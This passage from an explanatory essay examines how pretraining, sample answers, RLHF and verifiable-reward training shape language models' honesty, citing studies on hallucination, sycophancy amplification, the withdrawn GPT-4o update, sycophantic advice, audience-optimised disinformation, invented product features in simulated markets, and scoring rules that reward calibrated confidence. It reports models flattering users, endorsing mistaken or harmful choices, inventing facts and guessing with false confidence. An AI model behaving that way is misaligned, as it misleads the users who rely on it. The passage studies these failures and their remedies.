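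The theorem also doesn't explain every error. It predicts no errors about countries' capitals, which appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get those wrong. But publications also tend to appear many times, on authors' websites and in other papers' references, and models have been notorious for inventing them. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neural networks are worse than a database at storing such details.

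Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control every fact. They first trained simple models that predict each item only from the one before, using facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The models also became less calibrated, and under the theorem miscalibration can offset some of the errors.

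They then trained small language models on invented biographies, repeating some to make the models miscalibrated. In one model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced false statements by roughly 40%, apparently because the model kept to the facts it had learned best. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to modern chatbots, the same method increased false statements. Repeating biographies at the start of training reduced them, but only by 8–10%.

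### Learning from example answers

When developers then train the model on sample answers, the penalty for each word is still −ln q, but the words now come from the people who wrote the answers, or from another model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the base model and the version trained on sample answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers.

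The model learns to write like its demonstrators and to sound as confident as they do. Suppose a demonstrator looks up an obscure architect and writes "She was born on 12 March 1931", which is an honest and well-founded answer. If the pretraining text never mentioned the architect, the model can lower its penalty by memorising the date, but also by giving more probability to short, confident answers that contain a date. The second change carries over to questions about other architects the text never mentioned. If a demonstrator instead writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could answer correctly, the model learns not to give the answer.

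Some experiments support this concern. Miao and Kearns cite work in which training on unfamiliar examples increased false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new facts reduced false statements at first but later increased them.

A model can be calibrated across many answers and still sound too sure in each one. If it gives a different date each time it is asked about the architect, its confidence in any one date is low, as it should be, but it may still state each date as plain fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn. A user who asked only once would have seen a single date, with no sign that the model was guessing. DeepSeek-V3's training included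 more than sample answers, so the sample answers may not have caused this behaviour.

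## Training on human approval

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and mentions her mistaken belief that it does. A model trained only on ordinary text and sample answers might agree with her 20% of the time and correct her the other 80%. Developers usually then train the model on people's preferences, which can make it agree with her more or less often, depending on which answers people like.

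### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives every answer a number. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. They choose an answer 55% of the time if its reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. This step doesn't test whether an answer is true, so accuracy raises the reward only if raters recognise and prefer it.

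When developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, so the aim is to maximise

average reward − D/β

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β is the strength of the optimisation. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr). Answers with high rewards gain probability, and they gain more when β is larger.

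### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief. Suppose that every answer agreeing with the user about muscle earns 0.2 more than every answer correcting her, and that β is 5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(5 × 0.2), or 2.72. The share of answers that agree with her becomes

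(0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) = 0.40

A reward gap of 0.2 means raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so a slight preference has doubled the model's rate of agreement. If raters had preferred corrections by the same amount, the rate would have fallen to 8%.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
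| 5 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 36% |

If a model almost never agrees with the false belief when training starts, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Knowing a subject well therefore gives a model some protection, but strong enough optimisation overcomes it.

Real rewards vary from answer to answer, and a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 95% get 0, and the other 5%, which are unusually clear and kind, get 3. Agreement then rises from 20% to 26% with a β of 1, but falls to about 1% with a β of 3 because the few excellent corrections gain so much probability. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

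Raters might prefer agreement because they share the user's mistake, or because agreement seems kinder or more supportive even when they know the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found early evidence of this preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In their data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

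If shared mistakes are an important cause, the problem should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

### Which answers reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to stick to the facts. Three publicly available reward models then scored the answers.

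The reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, but on roughly 30–40% of them the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply.

The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging or confident language. The reward models had at most 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

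The researchers next checked whether these gaps predicted a change in behaviour. They had a separate model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed with users more often on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Across all the questions, the separate model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

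Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among corrections. (If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is necessary.) In the muscle example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, the penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

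They didn't test the penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty also leaves the original 20% in place. It requires someone to know which of the users' beliefs are false, whereas training with the Bayesian truth serum doesn't require knowing the right answers. If developers penalised all agreement instead, the model would learn to contradict users who are right.

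### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards for things such as being correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the economist's column, the company had given more weight to pleasing the audience relative to everything else.

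This was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. But Shapira and colleagues would expect this kind of feedback to cause problems, because the people who press the buttons are rating answers to their own questions.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Results from automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. It had used user approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether to release it, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that pleased people too much.

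OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help if users come to regret following flattering advice. But the reward would still come from the audience, and users who never discover that the advice was bad may remain satisfied.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to what expert testers notice, and to let some volunteers try new models early. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if users liked the model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that it had scored answers for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward in training. This method is similar to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. On OpenAI's own test, which used prompts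 designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, though the test covers only the kinds of flattery the company thought to look for.

### Advice that people like

Flattery is harder to measure when users ask for advice, because there is no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the advice of 11 language models with human judgments. They counted how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding answers that took no clear position.

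On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47% of them.

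According to the paper's headline, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the paper's charts suggest that the gap is 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 49%. The 11 models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced with newer models that may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either agreeable or critical.

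After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable model felt about one point more strongly on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In their letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

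People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. Training on these ratings would reward agreement, and training on return visits probably would too.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. People can be sceptical of chatbots in general and still accept a reply that takes their side.

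The experiments compared agreement with criticism and didn't include a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The results therefore don't show how users would rate a tactful answer that explained the other person's view without condemning the user's. If users like such answers as much as flattery, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing approval.

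### Competing for an audience

The same kind of reward can also encourage false claims about the world. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to work from, and told them to stay truthful.

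For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people choosing between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Both methods reward the model for pleasing an audience, but they differ from standard RLHF because neither uses a separate reward model.

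Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows how often it flagged a problem before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
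| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one post, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's rate on the same task fell by about a quarter, though it started much higher and remained above Qwen's after training. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about four pitches in 1,024, and the pitches became hardly any more popular with the simulated customers.

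El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales pitches increased again. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of four comparisons.

These mixed results make sense if the audience can't check the facts. It then rewards whatever it finds appealing, so false claims become more common only if they tend to appear in the more appealing messages. Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the same result, since training increases any trait that goes along with high reward, whether or not anyone wanted it.

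El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the pitch written after training in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so what the model had learned about persuasion also worked on people. This doesn't show that they preferred the false claims. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, which the simulated ones couldn't.

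### Giving AI sellers a reputation

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether customer complaints could keep such sellers honest. The researchers simulated an online market in which language models wrote product listings. Each model saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's real features. The researchers measured what share of the features it added were false.

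Instructions to be honest mostly failed to stop the models from inventing features. The researchers tried six wordings on four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, while also telling them to win at all costs. Between 43% and 93% of the features the models added were false, compared with 82–99% without any instruction to be honest. Only a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation helped much, and it worked mainly on the two commercial models. Other language models acting as buyers preferred listings with invented features at least 80% of the time.

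A platform usually can't check every product, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that reduces a seller's reputation, and so its future sales, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ covers complaints that buyers make by mistake. The researchers set it at about 7.5%, so a seller with a complaint rate of 7% loses nothing, while one with a rate of 12.5% pays for the extra five points.

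The penalty rises with reputation because buyers trust well-rated sellers and are less likely to notice when a listing misleads them. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation of zero. λ is based on an assumption about how quickly buyers become less watchful, since the platform can't observe this.

In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty but lost between 4% and 11% of them under the other penalties the researchers tried, because buyers sometimes complained by mistake. Buyers also suffered less harm, partly because dishonest sellers lost customers.

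But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each fall in reputation with a note telling the seller to reconsider its recent changes. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the model's memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most features, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

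Each model only read about what had happened in earlier rounds, so the experiment doesn't show what habits it would have formed if the researchers had used the penalty as its training reward. The scheme also depends on misled buyers finding out and complaining, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets become more honest when readers learn the truth. It fails if deceived buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. For example, a user whose chatbot wrongly tells her that muscle turns into fat may never have a reason to complain.

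### Raters who know more than readers

RLHF resembles news paid for by its audience because in both cases people reward what seems right or pleasant to them. But a developer can choose raters with relevant knowledge and tell them how to judge answers, which a newspaper can't do with its readers. For example, the developer can hire doctors to compare medical answers, give raters reliable sources, and instruct them to put accuracy before tone.

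A few careful raters can change whether training increases or reduces agreement. In the muscle example, 55% of raters preferred the agreeing answer. Suppose a quarter of them look up the facts and then choose the correction 90% of the time, while the others behave as before. Support for the agreeing answer falls to 44%. With the same optimisation strength of 5, training then reduces agreement from 20% to about 7% instead of doubling it.

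Raters need a reason to do that work, however. If they earn the same whichever answer they choose, they gain nothing by checking first, just like survey respondents. Instructions and sources help only if raters use them. Developers give up most of this control when they use thumbs-up buttons, because users choose what to rate and by what standard.

There is also a theoretical case that comparing two answers can reward honesty even when the rater doesn't know which is correct. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an informed system and one that is guessing. Both systems are rewarded only for being chosen. The judge has some knowledge of her own and wants to choose the informed system.

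Suppose the correct answer is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the judge has an estimate that is always within 25 of the truth. She can reject any answer farther than that from her estimate. If only one answer remains, it came from the informed system, but if both remain, she can't tell which one did.

If the judge tosses a coin in those cases, the guessing system does best by giving an answer near the middle. An answer of 50 passes her check half the time, while an answer of 100 passes only a quarter of the time. Hörner and Onuchic compare this to sycophancy because the system gives whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept.

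She can remove the advantage of safe answers by favouring the more extreme answer whenever both survive. In one version of the rule, she chooses it with a probability that rises from 50% for answers near the middle to 83% for answers at either end. This doesn't lower her chance of picking the right answer, because when the guessing system spreads its answers evenly, both surviving answers are equally likely to be right. The guessing system then gains nothing by giving safe answers, and the informed system does best by telling the truth.

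With these numbers, the judge picks the informed system 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the two systems would do better. If her estimate could be off by as much as 50, she would pick the informed system 67% of the time. Raters who know more therefore choose better, but even a poorly informed rater can give the informed system a reason to be honest.

The result differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which professional forecasters shift their forecasts towards what everyone expects. Their reward depends directly on their clients' opinion of them. Here the reward depends on which answer the judge chooses, so she can favour the less expected one when she thinks both are equally credible.

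A guessing system may return to safe guesses and avoid extreme answers if the assumptions change. This can happen when correct answers cluster near the middle, or when the judge already thinks one system is more likely to be informed. In the second case, the system with the better reputation guesses more cautiously. In both cases, the informed system still tells the truth.

Hörner and Onuchic offer no data on whether raters behave like their judge. When undecided, the judge favours the less expected answer, whereas people in Sharma and colleagues' data tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Her estimate may be imprecise, but it is unbiased. A rater who shares a popular misconception might reject the informed answer and choose the guess.

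The theory also requires one system to be better informed than the other. In RLHF, both answers often come from the same model and can contain the same mistake. If both say that muscle turns into fat, the rater has to reward one of them.

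## Training on answers that can be checked

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares each answer with an answer key. In the standard form, an answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, so a pleasant tone or a flattering opinion doesn't help. Both answers about muscle would earn 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says that almost every successful use of reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning had relied on this reward.

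During training, the model attempts each question several times. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose a question asks for an obscure date, and a correct answer earns 1 while any other response earns 0. Of ten attempts, six name a date, one of them correctly, and four say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.1, so the correct date scores 0.9 above the average and each of the other nine attempts scores 0.1 below it. These differences add up to +0.4 for the six guesses (0.9 − 0.5) and −0.4 for the four "I don't know" answers. Training therefore makes the model more likely to guess, although five of its six guesses were wrong.

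If all ten attempts had failed, they would have tied at zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the question. It would still have any habit of guessing it had picked up from other questions.

### An exam with no penalty for guessing

RLVR rewards accuracy, as a forecasting tournament does, but the model doesn't have to give a probability. This makes it more like an exam in which a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Kalai and colleagues point out that students bluff in such exams, and that a model has the same incentive. An answer with a chance p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess is better than a blank however small p is. The reward also favours false precision. If the correct answer is 30 September, a model that is sure only of the season would score zero for "sometime in autumn", but it might score by guessing an exact date.

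The reward also changes how much a model's answers vary. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. The model gets the most reward by always answering A, just as forecasters under the simple scoring rule did best by claiming certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues could measure a base model's confidence by asking a question 50 times and counting the answers, but RLVR rewards a model for giving the same answer every time.

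*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on systems that choose among fixed options, makes the same criticism and predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. It also describes a fix that subtracts the model's own probability for its chosen answer from the reward. If A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model chooses them at those rates, A earns 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 on average and B earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so training no longer favors either answer. On average, this reward moves the model in the same direction as training it directly on the Brier score.

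Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the tests that developers use to compare models. A developer who keeps the most accurate version selects for guessing, much as the editor selected for gloomy columnists. The researchers gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
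| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −0.05 | −0.56 |

O4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess because only right answers would count. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before but got only about six more right, so most of the answers it had withheld were wrong.

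Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing. Some answers can't be found by searching, such as the birthday of someone who never published it.

### Charging for wrong answers

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects

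p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
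| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam has done so too. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, so that it sets a threshold for how confident a model should be before answering. The right threshold depends on the use, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the test doesn't state a threshold, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit different users, but the score favours whichever one the test's designers had in mind. If the test does state one, the best policy is always to answer only when the chance of being right is above it.

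To see whether this would change which models developers prefer, the researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

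Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers applied a 1-point penalty without mentioning it, and 0.22 when they announced it. With announced penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models adjusted their behavior but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may adjust better.

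### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A threshold separates answers that are worth giving from those that aren't, but it doesn't distinguish an answer with a 76% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance. Damani and colleagues therefore ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier penalty, applied to the model's forecast of its own success.

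For an answer with a chance p of being right, the Brier penalty is smallest when q = p, and it then averages p(1 − p). The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% as its confidence scores 0.36 on average. If it gives 100% instead, it scores 1 when it is right and -1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.2. If it finds a better answer, with an 80% chance of being right, and gives 80% as its confidence, it averages 0.64, so the scoring rewards both accuracy and calibration.

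The reward for being right is essential because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when correct answers are also rewarded. An answer with calibrated confidence p then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average.

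| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward with Brier penalty | Average reward with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward for an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, than for any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The logarithmic score is proper, so the model still does best by reporting its honest confidence in whatever answer it gives. But the model also chooses the answer, which a tournament forecaster can't do because the organisers choose the events.

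Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a small guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty, it guessed right 34% of the time and was almost perfectly calibrated. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic penalty didn't make the model fall back on invalid answers, and the results were only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

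For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

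| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

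A calibration error of 0.37 is what one would expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. This model came close to that, with nearly all its stated confidences above 90%. Its stated confidence was also no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary training, which never rewarded the model for stating a confidence. Even so, on the six other datasets the model was less calibrated after training than before.

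A model that gets about 62% of its answers right could get a calibration error near zero by saying "62%" after every answer. The model trained with the Brier penalty did somewhat better, because its confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. The gains were also smaller in other tests. In training on mathematics problems, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. The second model in the table did nearly as well as the Brier penalty, so developers can also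 get useful confidence estimates without changing the reward, but they have to run two models.

Damani and colleagues also instructed their model to discuss possible mistakes before giving its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The same instructions reduced the error of the model with ordinary training only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the discussion.

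Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for abstaining: 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. From this reward, the model could have learned at most whether its chance of being right was above 50%. They add that a model that learns early to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

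### Training on questions about the future

The closest match to a forecasting tournament is training a model to forecast events whose outcomes developers already know. They can take a question from last year, show the model only the news published before a cutoff date, and score its forecast at once.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, used this method to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about politics, business, sport and other news, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 new questions.

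| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Rule that emphasises low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Rule that emphasises probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of events in the test that happened, would have scored 0.204. The untrained model scored only slightly better than that, and training roughly doubled the margin. Some of the gain may come from learning that most such questions end in "no", since the trained models gave low probabilities more often. They improved less at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. When an event that happened was compared with one that didn't, the one that happened had the higher forecast 72% of the time before training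 and 75% after training with the Brier reward.

In theory, all five rules favour the same honest forecast, but they differ in how strongly they reward getting closer to it. That difference affects what a model learns, because a model in training is always some distance from the best forecast. The rule that emphasises probabilities near 50% rewards forecasts of 5% and 15% almost equally, which may be why it did worst on questions where most events were unlikely. The difference between the Brier and logarithmic rewards is less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated those two runs with different random starting points, small differences in the overall scores changed.

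The training method can also remove a proper score's incentive for honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 30% and 10%. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.19 and 0.21, so training should favour 30%. But a common version of the method divides each attempt's difference from the group's average score by the spread of scores in the group. With two attempts, this makes every win or loss the same size. The 10% forecast wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 75% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 10%. A prize for first place distorts human forecasts for the same reason. Turtel and colleagues left out this step so that the scoring rule alone would determine the reward. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which would have favoured similarity to that model at the expense of accuracy.

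Some other additions to the reward are harmless. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents that update their predictions over time, proves that a penalty for badly formatted answers leaves the best forecast unchanged, because a valid answer never incurs it.

Some forecasting questions have no list of options, so the model has to name an answer as well as a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 of them. A Brier-type reward gave the model little reason to try hard questions, where its confidence was low. Adding a separate reward for right answers improved accuracy without making the Brier score worse. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses instead. Readers can use the stated probability to tell these guesses from knowledge, which they can't do with answers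 from a model trained with ordinary RLVR.

Training on past events has a risk that human tournaments don't. The model may have read about the outcome during pretraining, in which case it is remembering rather than forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on live questions and giving the reward once the outcomes are known. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each of eight consecutive days of training, then tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Copies from later days were generally more accurate.

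These models have better incentives than people in a tournament in one respect, because during training they have no clients to reassure or reputation to build, and nobody acts on their forecasts. But the results concern forecasts, and they don't show that a model trained this way also becomes more candid when a user asks about her health or business plan.

### What developers and benchmarks reward

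In mid-2025, the best-known tests still rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair one that may contain invented facts gets 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance.

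Some developers and benchmarks have begun to count errors or confidence:

| Developer or benchmark | What it measures or states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | A "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one | Suits only uses where a 50% chance of being right is good enough |
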